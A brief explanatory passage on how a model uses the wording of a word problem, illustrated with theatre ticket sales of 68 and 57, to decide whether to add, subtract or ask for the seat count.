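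No one knows an exact procedure for turning ordinary language into the right calculation. If a theatre sold 68 tickets on Saturday and 57 on Sunday, the user might want the total, the difference or the number of empty seats. The model has to use the wording of the question to select 68 + 57 or 68 − 57, or to identify that the number of seats in the theatre is also needed.
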